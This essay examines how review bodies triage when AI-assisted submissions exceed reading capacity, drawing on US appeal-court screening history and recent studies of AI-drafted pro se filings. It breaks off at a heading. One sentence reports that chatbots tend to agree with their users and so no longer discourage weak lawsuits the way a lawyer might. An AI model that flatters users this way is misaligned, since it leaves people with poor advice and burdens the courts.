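# When AI output exceeds what reviewers can read: what triage does to the quality of oversight

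## What review is for and how appeal courts came to sort their cases

In a review, someone other than the maker of a decision or piece of work checks it, with the power to approve, correct or reject it. A review institution is a body that does this regularly, such as an appeal court or the group of engineers who must approve a change before it enters a program. Every such body has a limited number of people who can read carefully. When they receive more than they can fully review, they turn to triage, giving some items more attention than others. Artificial intelligence has made this overload common, because a person with an AI system can produce a plausible program, legal brief or research paper far faster than another person can check it.

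Suppose an engineer maintains a shared piece of software and has forty hours a week to read the changes other people propose. A careful reading takes two hours, so the engineer can read twenty a week. Then contributors start writing with AI, and forty changes arrive each week, each as long as before and tidy on the surface. The engineer could read each one for an hour, or keep spending two hours on each and let the rest wait, which would leave a backlog of a thousand after fifty weeks. The third option is triage, which means picking the twenty that look risky, reading those carefully, and approving the others after a glance or on an assistant's recommendation. How well this works depends on whether those twenty really were the risky ones and on how much the engineer can catch at a glance.

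Code review of this kind is one of several jobs in which people now read AI output. Security teams must find out which vulnerability reports are real, meaning that the program does have a flaw an attacker could use. Journals and conferences send papers to peer reviewers. People who run AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, get requests to approve single actions such as deleting a file or making a payment. Reviewers in all these fields are new to the volume that AI brings. The US federal appeal courts, by contrast, have had too much to read since the 1960s. They have published counts of their filings, arguments and decisions for decades, and successive critics have used those counts against them. Judging differs from code review in important ways, but few other institutions have rationed expert reading for so long while others measured it.

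### What a second look does

An appeal court is usually said to have two jobs. *Structural and Other Alternatives for the Federal Courts of Appeals* (McKenna 1993), a report to Congress from the courts' own research agency, calls them error correction and law declaring. In error correction, the court aims to reach the right result in the case at hand by giving the losing party a "second look" from people who did not make the first decision. Law declaring is meant to help later cases come out right. When the court explains why it reads a statute one way, trial judges know how to apply it next time, and lawyers can tell their clients what to expect.

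Review also affects the people whose work is reviewed. McKenna quotes an older textbook on appeals, according to which review controls the effects of a trial judge's personal shortcomings and lends authority to the judgments that survive it. McKenna uses the phrase "visible rationality" for the traditional appeal, in which the parties argued in front of the judges who would decide the case and then usually received a signed decision with reasons. This let even the losing party see that someone had looked at the case.

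One's view of triage depends heavily on how many of these functions one counts. *Judicial Attention as a Scarce Resource* (2013), by the legal scholar Marin Levy, treats judges' time as the input of an appeal court and counts only error correction and law development as outputs, on the ground that there is less agreement about other goals, such as legitimacy. By that measure, a brief reading of an easy case loses almost nothing, provided the result is right. If showing the loser that a judge weighed the case also counts as an output, every shortened appeal loses something, even when the result is correct.

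### How a federal appeal works

Most federal cases begin in one of 94 district courts, where a judge, sometimes with a jury, hears witnesses and decides. According to U.S. Courts, the judiciary's official site, these districts form twelve regional circuits, each with its own court of appeals, and a thirteenth court of appeals handles specialised matters such as patents. The losing side is normally entitled to appeal. Someone who loses before a federal agency, for instance in an immigration case, can usually ask a court of appeals to review the decision.

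An appeal court hears no witnesses and takes no new evidence. The appellant, the side that lost, files a brief, a written argument setting out the errors in the first decision, and the winner files one in reply. A panel of three judges considers the briefs and may also hear oral argument, in which each side gets about fifteen minutes, according to U.S. Courts' *Appeals*. The judges then vote, one writes the opinion, and a judge in the minority may write a dissent, as the Judicial Learning Center explains. By custom, a later panel of the same court may not overrule an earlier one, so a precedential opinion settles the question for the whole circuit unless the full court or the Supreme Court overrules it.

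The Supreme Court seldom reviews appeal court decisions. It decided 68 argued cases in its 2024 term, while the regional appeal courts published 3,369 precedential decisions in fiscal year 2024 and decided many more appeals without setting precedent, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026) and the courts' own figures. A miss, meaning a serious error that passes review, will therefore usually stand.

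Appeal judges would not recheck everything even if they had unlimited time. They mostly consider complaints that the appellant already raised at trial, and they let harmless errors stand. The standard of review determines how closely they examine a complaint. The Ninth Circuit (2022), the largest regional appeal court, describes this standard as the amount of deference the court owes, meaning how far it accepts the first decision-maker's judgment instead of judging afresh.

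Georgetown Law's *Identifying and Understanding Standards of Review* (2019) places the standards on a scale of deference to the original decision. At one end, appeal courts review questions of law *de novo*, deciding what a statute means as if nobody had decided before. A trial judge's finding of fact stands unless it is clearly erroneous, partly because the trial judge was in a better position to assess the evidence. Formal agency decisions get more deference, and the court checks only whether substantial evidence supports them. Further along the scale, decisions that the law leaves to a judge's discretion stand unless the judge abused that discretion. At the far end are decisions that courts do not review at all, such as a prosecutor's choice not to bring charges.

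The standard of review can decide a case. Asylum-seekers must show a fear of persecution, and the circuits long disagreed about how closely to check an agency's finding that the harm was too slight to count. Valdez (2026), in *Unanimous Supreme Court Deals Yet Another Blow to Noncitizens’ Access*, counts six circuits that judged the point afresh and five that deferred to the agency. In March 2026, in *Urias-Orellana v. Bondi*, the Supreme Court unanimously chose deference, so judges in those six circuits can no longer decide the point for themselves. Under the test described by Dallas (2026), in *Court unanimously sides with government in immigration dispute*, the asylum-seeker wins only if every reasonable factfinder would have had to find the required fear.

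Deference saves labour, as triage does, but appellants can see which standard applies and argue about it, because a public rule sets the standard by the type of question. This may not be true of how much time a case gets. McKenna reports the worry that parties cannot argue about which appeals judges hear in open court, and may not see that choice at all.

### From full treatment to two tracks

In 1950, when there were 73 filings a year for each judgeship, the judges could hear argument in nearly every appeal, discuss it in chambers and publish a full opinion. By 1978 there were 137 filings per judgeship, and when Levy wrote in 2013 there were about 330 (55,126 appeals filed in 2011, divided by 167 judgeships).

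This measure counts appeals filed, many of which end on procedural grounds before any judge considers their substance. In fiscal year 2011 the courts decided 30,290 appeals on the merits, about 181 per judgeship. Each of those needed three judges, which works out to about 540 votes per judgeship that year. Judgeships are the seats Congress has authorised, so the count includes vacant seats and leaves out senior judges, who are semi-retired but still take cases. According to McKenna, senior judges accounted for almost 12 percent of judges' participations in 1991, and visiting judges for another 7 percent.

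Most of the longer series below comes from Levy's (2021) testimony to Congress, *The Need for New Lower Court Judgeships, 30 Years in the Making*. The 2011 row is from the earlier article, and the last row adds up the circuit figures in U.S. Courts' *U.S. Court of Appeals Summary* for the year to June 2026.

| Year | Judgeships | Appeals filed | Filings per judgeship | Courts counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
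| 1950 | 75 | 5,443 | 73 | regional and specialised |
| 1964 | 88 | 6,736 | 77 | regional and specialised |
| 1978 | 144 | 19,657 | 137 | regional and specialised |
| 1990 | 179 | 42,364 | 237 | regional and specialised |
| 2005 | 179 | 71,555 | 400 | regional and specialised |
| 2011 | 167 | 55,126 | 330 | regional only |
| 2019 | 179 | 50,887 | 284 | regional and specialised |
| 2026 | 167 | 44,203 | 265 | regional only |

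The 1978 figure understates the judges' workload at the time because it includes 35 judgeships that Congress created in October of that year. Divided among the 109 seats that existed before, the same filings come to about 180 per seat. Congress kept adding seats until 1990 but had created no more when Levy testified in 2021. Filings peaked in 2005, after a wave of immigration cases, and then fell for years. They have recently risen again. U.S. Courts' *U.S. Court of Appeals* lists 39,788 in the regional courts for fiscal year 2024 and 41,824 for 2025.

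The law professors William Richman and William Reynolds attribute the rapid growth in caseload to a larger population, more federal legislation, and Supreme Court rulings that found new rights in the Constitution, according to *Judging Justice on Appeal*, Levy's (2014) review of their book. McKenna adds that losing parties became more willing to appeal. About one district court case in forty led to an appeal in 1950, and one in eight did by 1989. The rise was steepest in criminal cases, from one in 121 to one in five, helped by wider access to lawyers and, after 1984, a new right to appeal against sentences. McKenna notes that an appeal costs little compared with the rest of a lawsuit, so the expense may not deter people with weak cases. The number of appeals thus depended on how easy it was to file one as well as on how many initial decisions there were to dispute.

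The courts could not turn cases away or appoint more judges, so they shortened the work:

- **Unpublished decisions.** In 1964 the Judicial Conference, the judiciary's policy-making body, decided that courts need publish only opinions of "general precedential value". Each circuit then made rules for unpublished decisions, which are usually short and do not bind later panels.
- **Screening and fewer arguments.** In 1968 the Fifth Circuit, in the South, began to move away from offering argument in most cases. A 1979 amendment to the federal rules made the practice general. As the Fourth Circuit's *FAQs* set out, a panel may skip argument if all three judges find that the appeal is frivolous, that a recent decision has settled the main issue, or that argument would not significantly help.
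- **Staff attorneys.** From 1973 the courts received money for lawyers who work for the court as a whole and not for one judge. They screen cases and often draft the decisions. Congress authorised permanent offices for them by 1982.
- **Summary dispositions.** Some courts went further and affirmed decisions with little or no explanation.

The courts also cut the time for argument and limited the length of briefs, and several set up programmes to settle civil appeals before judges saw them. The main measures applied to the same cases, so together they formed a system. Levy found that appeals without argument tend to be the ones that staff attorneys prepare, and that these almost always end in unpublished decisions. Appeals therefore follow either a full track, with complete review by the judges, or a short track, with a quick decision often prepared by someone other than the judges.

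McKenna found that the median time to decide an appeal on the merits stayed at about 300 days from 1985 to 1992 while filings climbed. The courts kept up by changing what they did with each case, so the strain was hard to see from waiting times alone. They kept using the shortcuts after the load fell. In 1991 they heard argument in 10,321 appeals. In 2019, with the same number of seats and a load well below the 2005 peak, they heard argument in 6,056. Part of the explanation is that they decided more appeals on the merits in 2019, 32,086 compared with 23,071 in 1991. But deciding appeals without argument, which the courts had adopted to get through a surge, had plainly become their ordinary way of working.

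Richman and Reynolds regard this as an injustice. On their account, a company with good lawyers still gets the old treatment, while a poor litigant with a dull, repetitive problem and no lawyer gets a second-hand version. They compare the appeal courts to the Supreme Court, which chooses its cases, except that Congress never gave the appeal courts that choice. Levy accepts much of the description but thinks the comparison is overstated, because judges still vote on every short-track case. Levy also objects to judging the courts by the standards of a time when they had a quarter of the work. Levy thinks it is fairer to ask whether the existing judges could use their time better, and many short-track appeals do raise narrow issues that the court has seen many times before.

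The judges were divided. In a 1992 survey that McKenna reports, a fifth of the appeal judges who answered thought that the shortcuts had already lowered the quality of justice unacceptably, while 64 percent did not agree that quality had diminished. McKenna could not settle the matter because there was no accepted measure of whether an appeal had been decided correctly, and said only that the courts had kept up "without obvious harm". Levy's defence also rests on an untested assumption, that the courts can tell in advance which cases need less attention. Levy says that this assumption can and should be tested.

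## Counting what arrives and how much reviewers can read

Appeal courts turned to triage because they had more appeals than they had time for. To find out whether another review institution is in the same position, its managers need to know how many items arrive each day, how many minutes it takes to read one properly, and how many minutes reviewers have for reading each day. Multiplying the first two numbers gives the time that full review would need. If that is more time than the reviewers have, the institution is overloaded.

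Ten reviewers who each read for six hours a day have 3,600 minutes between them. If a proper reading takes 30 minutes, they can finish 120 items a day. If intake doubles to 240 items a day, reading them all properly would take 7,200 minutes, twice what the team has. The reviewers could cut every reading to 15 minutes, or keep to 30 and let the backlog grow by 120 items a day. They could also give some items more time than others, for instance 30 minutes each for 40 items (1,200 minutes) and 12 minutes each for the other 200 (2,400 minutes).

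Every response to overload is one of these or a mixture of them, unless the institution gets more reading time, receives fewer items, or finds a faster way to read items properly. Approving half the items unread is an extreme form of unequal treatment, since 120 items get 30 minutes each and the rest get none. The appeal courts' full and short tracks are a milder form.

Intake is the easiest of the three numbers to obtain, and most publications on AI and overload concern intake, whether of lawsuits, code or security reports. Intake alone can be very misleading, because some items take much longer to review than others. The 120 extra items in the example add 1,200 minutes of work if they are short and clear and need 10 minutes each, but 7,200 minutes if they are long and muddled and need an hour each.

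### More lawsuits without lawyers

Some of the most detailed figures come from the federal district courts, whose judges, like appeal judges, have to deal with whatever people file. *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026) examined more than 4.5 million civil cases filed since fiscal year 2005. (This is Joshua Levy, an economist in training, not the legal scholar Marin Levy.) The study left out prisoners' cases and mass litigation and matched the remaining cases to 46 million docket entries. A docket is the court's log of a case, with an entry for each motion, response, order or hearing.

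Shah and Levy studied *pro se* litigants, people who bring or defend a case without a lawyer. They find it hard to write a federal complaint, the document that opens a lawsuit, and a chatbot makes this much easier. From 2005 to 2022, about 11 percent of cases involved a *pro se* litigant, with little change from year to year. The share was 11.4 percent in fiscal year 2023, then rose to 14.5 percent in 2024 and 16.8 percent in 2025. The number of these cases rose from an average of 23,210 a year to 41,490, while the number of cases in which both sides had lawyers did not fall.

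Each case also generated more docket entries on average. In the 54 district courts with complete docket data, unrepresented cases filed in the second quarter of 2025 produced 158 percent more entries per court in their first 180 days than the pre-AI average. Entries per case rose by 38 percent, from 16.9 to 23.3, so the number of cases per court must have risen by about 87 percent (2.58 / 1.38 ≈ 1.87). A court that counted only its cases would have missed nearly half of the growth in entries. Entries per case rose less in cases with lawyers, from 18.2 to 22.5.

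Despite all this, the cases took about as long as before. Recent data can mislead, because among cases filed a few months ago only the quick ones have ended. Shah and Levy therefore counted only cases filed at least 180 days before their data stopped. The share that ended within 180 days was about the same as in 2015–2019. Since there were so many more cases, the number that ended within 180 days roughly doubled, from about 2,000 to over 4,000 per quarter.

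Shah and Levy's data do not show how the courts managed this. The new filings may have needed less time, judges and their staff may have found extra hours, or each filing may have received less attention. Steady waiting times would not show that courts were handling cases as before, because McKenna found that waiting times in the appeal courts of the late 1980s stayed flat while those courts were changing how they handled cases.

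Shah and Levy also found little change in the quality of the cases, judging by how they ended. Judges dismissed about 60 percent of resolved unrepresented cases before AI and 63 percent afterwards. Settlements rose from roughly 20 percent to 23 percent, losses fell from 19 percent to 13 percent, and wins stayed below 1 percent. These figures measure quality only indirectly, because they also depend on how judges treat cases.

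*The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026), a paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning, found much the same rise in about 2.8 million filings. Unrepresented plaintiffs brought 11.3 percent of cases before ChatGPT came out in November 2022 and 16.9 percent afterward. By the last quarter of fiscal year 2025, they were bringing 22.3 percent.

Cohen-Sasson's results on quality are less reassuring, however. The paper scores complaints for three features of AI prose: sentences of even length, words that AI overuses, and a varied vocabulary. Some complaints written before ChatGPT also score highly, but among complaints written freely rather than on a court form, the share with high scores has since risen by 13.9 percentage points. Courts dismissed 61.1 percent of the high-scoring complaints and 53.6 percent of the others from the same period. The high-scoring ones also ended more often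 before the defendant answered (47.8 percent compared with 39.0 percent). Win rates did not differ reliably. These comparisons cover only finished cases, and many recent cases are still open.

Both studies can be right. If a seventh of all complaints have a dismissal rate 7.5 points above the rest, the overall rate rises by only about one point, which is too small to notice in Shah and Levy's totals.

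### Did AI bring these cases to court?

Shah and Levy do not claim to have proved that AI caused the rise. Everyone with an internet connection got access to the same chatbots at the same time, so the only comparison available is with the same courts in earlier years. Their argument rests on when and where the rise occurred. It followed two decades of stability and happened almost everywhere. In 2025, all but six states had more unrepresented cases than in any single year from 2005 to 2022. The rise was concentrated in areas such as civil rights and foreclosure, where writing the complaint is a large part of the work, and barely affected patent cases.

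Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* objects that other things were changing too. Household debt had grown to $18.8 trillion by the end of 2025, and more people were falling behind on car loans and credit cards. In 2025 federal agencies that used to sue on behalf of ordinary people were dropping cases and losing lawyers, which may have left people to sue for themselves. The response also notes that filings began to rise in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and that unrepresented filings rose after the 2008 financial crisis.

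Jason Tashea of the National Center for State Courts, which supports and studies state courts, raises the same economic explanation in Law360's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success*. Tashea accepts that people use AI to write their filings, since people now use it to write everything, but says nobody has been able to establish whether AI is bringing cases that would otherwise never have reached a court.

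The critics' alternative explanations do not fit the figures very well, though they are right that the case is unproven. People who fall behind on debts usually become defendants. Yet the number of cases in which only the defendant lacked a lawyer fell from an average of 4,650 a year to 3,896 in 2025, while the number in which only the plaintiff lacked one nearly doubled, from 19,705 to 39,167. The retreat of the federal agencies may well have added to the jump in 2025, but it cannot explain why the share had already reached 14.5 percent in fiscal year 2024, which ended in September 2024.

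Zhang, Esposito and Yang (2026), in *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work*, compared ordinary civil cases with prisoners' petitions in the same 89 districts. (All three work for micro1, a company that publishes tests of legal AI.) A new filing fee or a change in how clerks record cases would affect both groups, but prisoners presumably have much less access to chatbots, so their petitions are a partial substitute for courts without AI. Between 2022 and 2025, the unrepresented share of ordinary cases rose by 6.6 percentage points relative to prisoners' petitions, or by 5.7 points after adjusting for an earlier trend. The gap had widened by only 0.3 points by 2023 and 1.5 points by 2024, so most of the increase came after 2024.

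This comparison has two weaknesses. About nine in ten prisoners already filed without a lawyer, so that share had little room to rise. Zhang and colleagues also ran the comparison in odds, which partly allows for this, and the odds still rose by a factor of about 1.7. The second weakness is harder to fix, because credit card debt and the retreat of federal agencies affect people outside prison much more than prisoners, so the comparison cannot rule them out as causes. Zhang and colleagues leave the exact cause open.

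Their figures do contain two pieces of evidence against a mainly economic explanation. From 2005 to 2022, a period that includes the 2008 crisis, the unrepresented share of ordinary cases stayed between 9.5 and 12.1 percent. And filings did not rise in California's small-claims courts, where lawyers may not appear and the complaint is a one-page form. Hardship should increase filings there too, while chatbots would make little difference because they save hardly any work on such a short form.

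AI therefore probably explains a good part of the rise in the federal courts, though nobody can yet say how much. Less is known about the state courts, which handle over 90 percent of US cases. Law360's *More AI-Generated Filings Could Be Coming To State Courts* cites National Center figures showing that civil cases there rose from 11.3 million in 2022 to 12.5 million in 2023, an increase driven by contract disputes. Diane Robinson, a researcher at the National Center, says that court administrators do not know for certain whether AI is responsible.

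A court staffing its intake office for next month does not need to settle this dispute, because the filings need reading whatever caused them. The cause matters more for planning several years ahead. Filings that come from a wave of bad debts should fall when the economy improves, but there is no similar reason to expect drafting to become harder again.

### Counting what AI wrote

Shah and Levy tried to count the filings that AI helped to write. They ran a commercial detector called Pangram on 1,600 complaints, 200 from each year from 2019 to 2026. It flagged only one of the 800 complaints from before 2023, then 1 percent in 2023, 3.5 percent in 2024, 10.5 percent in 2025 and 18 percent in early 2026.

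The last figure is based on 36 flagged complaints out of 200, so chance alone could have moved it several points either way (the 95 percent interval is about 13 to 24 percent). The complaints also came from a public archive that gets most of its documents from lawyers, journalists and researchers, and relatively few from unrepresented people. If unrepresented people use AI more than lawyers do, the true share across all complaints is higher.

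Georgetown Law distrusts the detector. The study that Shah and Levy cite for the detector's accuracy did not test it on legal text. Detectors have wrongly flagged writing by people whose first language is not English, and they often miss AI text that someone has paraphrased. The detector flagged only one of 800 older complaints, which partly answers the worry about false alarms, at least for the kind of complaint in the archive. That result does not show how much AI text the detector misses.

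Stanford researchers have since found that one detector flagged anywhere from 10 to 98 percent of the same complaints from Santa Clara County, California, depending on its settings. *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses*, a November 2026 summary from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), reports the finding. Detectors rely on telltale habits of style, and legal writing shows fewer of them because it has a narrow vocabulary and repeats a lot of standard wording. Detector makers may also not have trained their products on legal text.

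The remedy is to calibrate the detector on documents of known origin. To illustrate the simplest method with invented numbers, suppose that at one setting a detector flags 5 percent of human documents, 80 percent of AI documents, and 35 percent of this year's filings. If *x* is the true AI share, then 0.80*x* + 0.05(1 − *x*) = 0.35, which gives *x* = 0.40. A stricter setting might flag 1 percent of human documents and 40 percent of AI documents. It would flag only 16.6 percent of the same filings, but the same correction would again give an AI share of 40 percent.

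Complaints from before ChatGPT can serve as the human documents. For the AI documents, the Stanford researchers used filings in which judges had found citations to nonexistent court decisions, a typical AI error. They took nearly 1,000 of these filings from a public database that the legal researcher Damien Charlotin keeps, according to Focal News' *Stanford Study Finds AI Use in Bay Area Civil Lawsuits Surged* (2026). Together with a set of controls, the filings form a benchmark called PhantomDocket. A method called ScoreMix then calibrates the detectors' scores and estimates what share of new filings look more like the ones with fake citations than like those from before ChatGPT.

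By this measure, more than a third of the 2026 Santa Clara complaints the researchers examined showed signs of AI, up from almost none in 2022. The figure excludes debt-collection cases. KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* (2026) reports that it also holds for San Francisco. Focal News reports that the share among unrepresented people in Santa Clara rose from 19 percent in 2024 to 72 percent in 2026, while the share among lawyers was about a third.

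Someone who files a fake citation has probably pasted in AI text without checking it. Filings by people who use AI more carefully may look different, and if so, the method would miss some of them. Stanford HAI does call its estimates conservative. The three headline figures also measure different things. Stanford's figure of one third covers two California counties in 2026, Shah and Levy's 18 percent covers federal complaints that mostly come from lawyers, and Cohen-Sasson's 13.9 percent is an average over almost three years for unrepresented people in two types of case.

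### How long an item takes to review

Even if a court could detect every AI-assisted filing, it could not work out from that how many readers it needs, because AI can make a filing either easier or harder to deal with. According to *How courts are coping with a flood of AI-generated lawsuits* (2026), Judge Braswell and many other judges find AI-assisted cases easier to rule on, although the surge may be adding to their workload. Law360 quotes Judge Patrick Schiltz of Minnesota, who dismissed a suit from a litigant without a lawyer, objecting that a litigant cannot "dump hundreds of pages" on a court and expect it to sift through them. A defence lawyer in the same article describes a plaintiff who filed five or six very long amended complaints, apparently with AI's help. The court struck most of them and then threw out the case, though the defence lawyer thought it could have won some money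 if the plaintiff had been represented.

Cohen-Sasson's high-scoring complaints show how polished writing can add to reviewers' work. They contain more legal citations than the others, a median of 6.0 per thousand words compared with 4.4, and someone may have to look each one up. Yet they fail more often and sooner. Cohen-Sasson suggests to Law360 that AI has removed two filters that used to stop weak cases before they reached a court: the effort of writing a complaint and the advice of a lawyer. A lawyer might have advised against filing, whereas a chatbot tends to agree with its user. A case that fails early leaves a short docket, but a judge or clerk still has to read the complaint closely enough to see what is wrong with it.

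Docket entries come closer to measuring work than cases do, but an entry can be a one-line scheduling order or a hundred-page motion. The surest way to find out how long review takes is to time reviewers. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) timed reviewers with and without an AI assistant on the judgments that courts give when a defendant never responds. On the legal requirements that involve the most searching through documents, the assistant cut the time by up to 34 percent and errors by up to 62 percent.

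Worledge and colleagues also checked 188 debt cases in which the Superior Court of Los Angeles had already granted such a judgment. In 4 percent, they found defects serious enough that the court should not have granted it. Another 10 percent had inconsistencies that called for a smaller award, and 32 percent had errors that needed correcting before judgment. The court seems to have given these cases less attention than they needed, though the audit cannot show whether more time alone would have caught the errors.

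The audit also shows why a team should not rely on its ordinary time records to find out how long an item needs. The ten reviewers who cut every reading to 15 minutes would record 240 items at 15 minutes each. That adds up to exactly the 3,600 minutes they have, so the records would show no shortfall. To find the time an item really needs, they would have to time full readings of randomly chosen items, however long the queue was.

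Ten such readings a week would take about 300 of the team's 18,000 minutes, less than 2 percent. Reviewers who already count their items, or try to estimate how many of them AI wrote, should also measure how long a full reading takes, because that determines how many items they can read properly. Of the 240 items that arrive each day, the team can properly read 180 if AI has made them clearer and a full reading now takes 20 minutes, but only 80 if AI has made them longer and a full reading takes 45 minutes.

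## Sorting items into tracks

A team that can properly read only 120 of the 240 items that arrive each day has to choose which 120. It does this at screening, a first look that sends each item to the full track or the short track. Screening is hard because the screener has to guess how much reading an item needs before anyone has read it. Appeal courts make this guess in quite different ways.

### How the appeal courts screen

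The Fifth Circuit, then a court of fifteen judges spread over six southern states, began screening in December 1968. Haworth (1973), in *Screening and Summary Procedures in the United States Courts of Appeals*, describes the steps. Once both sides had filed their briefs, the case went in rotation to a judge on one of five standing panels of three. That judge put it in one of four classes:

- Class I: frivolous appeals.
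- Class II: appeals that might raise a serious question but did not need oral argument.
- Class III: appeals that needed fifteen minutes of argument for each side.
- Class IV: appeals that needed the full thirty minutes for each side.

A case in Class III or IV went straight to the argument calendar. The other two judges had to agree before a case went in Class I or II, so any one of the three could send it to argument. If they all agreed, the first judge drafted a decision, but the case still went to the argument calendar if any of them doubted the result. This happened to 31 cases between the end of 1968 and September 1969. The judges had put 218 cases in Classes I and II by June, so they moved at most one in seven.

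The only test was whether the judges would find oral argument helpful, and a case could fail it without being weak. In fiscal year 1972 the court put 1,050 of 1,777 cases in the first two classes, only two of them in Class I. Nearly a fifth of that year's summary-calendar decisions were signed opinions, which Haworth takes as a sign that those cases raised at least a new or arguable point. One of these opinions apparently rejected a Sixth Circuit decision, creating a conflict between the two courts.

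The test was so loose that the judges' own convenience could influence how they classified a case. A judge who chose Class III or IV normally passed the case on to whichever panel heard argument next. But for part of 1971, the court made the screening panel hear those cases itself. The share in Class II rose to almost 70 percent, from less than half the year before, then fell back to 55 percent once the experiment ended. The appeals had presumably not become easier during those months, but the judges had less reason to send a hard case to argument when they would have to hear it themselves.

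Haworth also checked whether results changed. In 1965–1968 the Fifth Circuit reversed 819 of 3,026 decisions. In 1970 and 1971, with screening in place, it reversed 709 of another 3,026. The reversal rate fell from 27.1 to 23.4 percent, a drop that chance alone would produce about twice in a thousand tries. The rate rose from 25.9 to 30.0 percent in the Third Circuit and from 21.4 to 26.9 percent in the Seventh, neither of which screened in those years.

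These figures are consistent with the suspicion that some people who deserved to win lost because nobody heard their argument, but as Haworth points out, they do not prove it. Appeals in the Fifth Circuit were growing fast, and a larger share of them may have been weak. In mid-1970 the court also began affirming some decisions without any opinion, which alone could have lowered the reversal rate. And some of the missing reversals may have been ones the court would have been wrong to make.

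By 2010, court staff did much of the first review of appeals. For *The Mechanics of Federal Appeals*, Levy interviewed judges, clerks and staff attorneys in five eastern circuits in 2010 and 2011, because the courts seldom write these practices down. The shares in the last column are mostly Levy's estimates.

| Circuit | Who first decides whether a case needs argument | Filings per active judge | Share of merits decisions kept off the argument calendar |
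|---|---|---|---|
| D.C. | A staff attorney, early on and again once all briefs are in | 131 | 20–30% |
| First | The senior staff attorney, from the briefs | 255 | about 71% |
| Second | Nobody: a rule takes out most immigration appeals | 537 | about 45% |
| Third | The judges, from the briefs, after rules take out most immigration and unrepresented appeals | 282 | 17–27% |
| Fourth | Lawyers in the clerk's office | 373 | almost 88% |

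The First and Third Circuits had similar numbers of filings per judge, but the First kept about three times as large a share of its cases off the argument calendar. Part of the gap closes later, because judges in the Third often cancel argument in cases already on the calendar. Even so, the size of the short track clearly depends on what judges see as their job, as well as on how busy they are. The Third Circuit's judges had decided that staff should not choose which cases get argument.

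In all five circuits, a judge can send back a short-track case for argument, but only if the judge notices that it needs one. In the Fourth Circuit, panels decide 45 to 75 of the simplest appeals in a single telephone conference, and they rarely send one to argument. Staff attorneys there can also move a case to the argument calendar without asking a judge, if a supervisor agrees and both sides have lawyers. When the appellant has no lawyer, the staff attorney must first persuade a panel to appoint one.

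The parties have less say. Four of the five circuits let them explain in writing why they want oral argument. The D.C. Circuit gives them ten days to object after it decides against argument, but such motions are "disfavored" under its rule. The Ninth Circuit once gave at least fifteen minutes of argument to any lawyer who asked the clerk, but ended the practice after about a year.

### Judging the item or judging its category

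Staff attorneys in the D.C. Circuit try to predict how difficult an appeal will be by looking at whether it raises a new question of law, how many issues and parties it has, and how long the record is. Screeners can also sort cases by what is at stake, as the Third Circuit does when it sets up a special panel for each death penalty case.

The same staff attorneys also look at whether the appellant has a lawyer. This is a proxy, a feature that is easy to see and often goes along with what the screener wants to know. Case type is another. A clerk can apply a proxy in seconds without opening the brief, and two clerks will apply it the same way, but they may disagree about whether argument would be helpful.

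A court may also choose its categories for reasons that have little to do with difficulty. The Second Circuit used to put appeals that concerned only the length of a sentence on its short track. When filings per judge fell, the judges had more time, so the court moved these appeals back to the regular calendar even though they had not become harder.

Suppose a court receives 1,000 appeals and can fully read 500 of them. In half of the appeals the appellant has a lawyer, and 80 of these deserve to win. Of the other 500, 20 deserve to win. If the court fully reads only the appeals from people with lawyers, it can find 80 of the 100 that deserve to win. Choosing at random would find about 50, so the rule makes fairly good use of the court's time.

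Sorting appeals by whether the person has a lawyer also means that the 20 people with good appeals and no lawyer have no chance of a full reading, while all 420 people with bad appeals and a lawyer get one. Collecting more records of outcomes will not correct the rule. If the short track rejects all 20, the court's records will show that appeals without lawyers never succeed, which will seem to justify keeping them on the short track.

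Real courts apply this proxy to a very mixed group. Unrepresented appellants brought 27,143 of the 55,126 appeals filed in 2011. Levy informally reviewed a few weeks of these cases that summer and found claims about police searches, bankruptcy, the right to a speedy trial, treatment in jail before trial, and discrimination at work. Someone sorting by subject or difficulty would be unlikely to group these cases together.

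### The dispute over unequal attention

Levy nevertheless defends most of what the courts do. Levy argues that if judges want to correct as many errors as possible and clarify the law where it is unclear, they should spend less time on appeals that raise issues the court sees constantly, appeals that are plainly frivolous, and appeals that have already had a meaningful review. A frivolous appeal might claim that an indictment is invalid because it spells the defendant's name in capital letters. A Social Security claim has already had a meaningful review, since it goes before an administrative judge, an appeals council and a district court before it reaches the appeals court.

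The courts' short-track categories match this list fairly well. Immigration, bail and sentencing appeals tend to repeat the same issues. Criminal appeals are mostly hopeless when the defendant's lawyer has told the court there is no good argument to make. Cases with new issues, long records or many parties tend to get oral argument, and these are the cases in which errors are hard to find or the law needs explaining.

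Levy's critics look at who ends up on which track. Richman and Reynolds write that "those without power receive less (and different) justice". The law professors David Vladeck and Mitu Gulati call this arrangement "two separate and unequal tracks". A track made up largely of prisoners, immigrants and benefit claimants seems hard to reconcile with the oath federal judges swear to "do equal right to the poor and to the rich".

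Levy's own account provides some of the best support for the critics. Labour disputes and bankruptcies have usually had an earlier review too, but a report by the Federal Judicial Center, the courts' research agency, mentions no court that routinely sends them to the short track. If earlier review were the real reason for using that track, we would expect to find employers' and creditors' appeals there as well as benefit claimants'. There may be an innocent explanation, such as that these cases raise more varied questions of law.

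Repetition also saves less time than it seems to. Most asylum appeals raise the same issue, whether substantial evidence supports the agency's finding that the applicant was not believable. A judge who has seen this issue five hundred times knows the legal test, but still has to read what this applicant said and compare it with the agency's reasons, which takes as long as it did the first time. The immigration board's earlier review may not have helped much, since one appeal judge called one of the board's opinions "characteristically perfunctory".

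Levy answers that the courts have to work with the judges they have. Because the judges' hours are fixed, an hour spent on the capital-letters argument is taken from someone else's case. Dividing the time equally would also hurt people whose cases are too complicated for anyone to get right in the average amount of time. This argument is right if the hours are limited, and critics who accept that limit would have to say which cases judges should spend less time reading.

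Levy's theory does not justify sorting appeals by whether the appellant has a lawyer. Levy admits that unrepresented appeals are the one large group that does not fit the theory, because they come from every area of law and most have had no extra layer of review. Judges put them on the short track because they presume that many are frivolous. That may be true, but it is a reason to check each appeal quickly for signs of a real claim, and sorting by category skips that check.

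In *Attention Supplicants*, Michalski (2020) asks a more basic question: "Is full attention a precondition for just adjudication?" If it is, better sorting cannot help; otherwise, the dispute is over whether the short track gets more cases wrong.

### Predicting each case from past decisions

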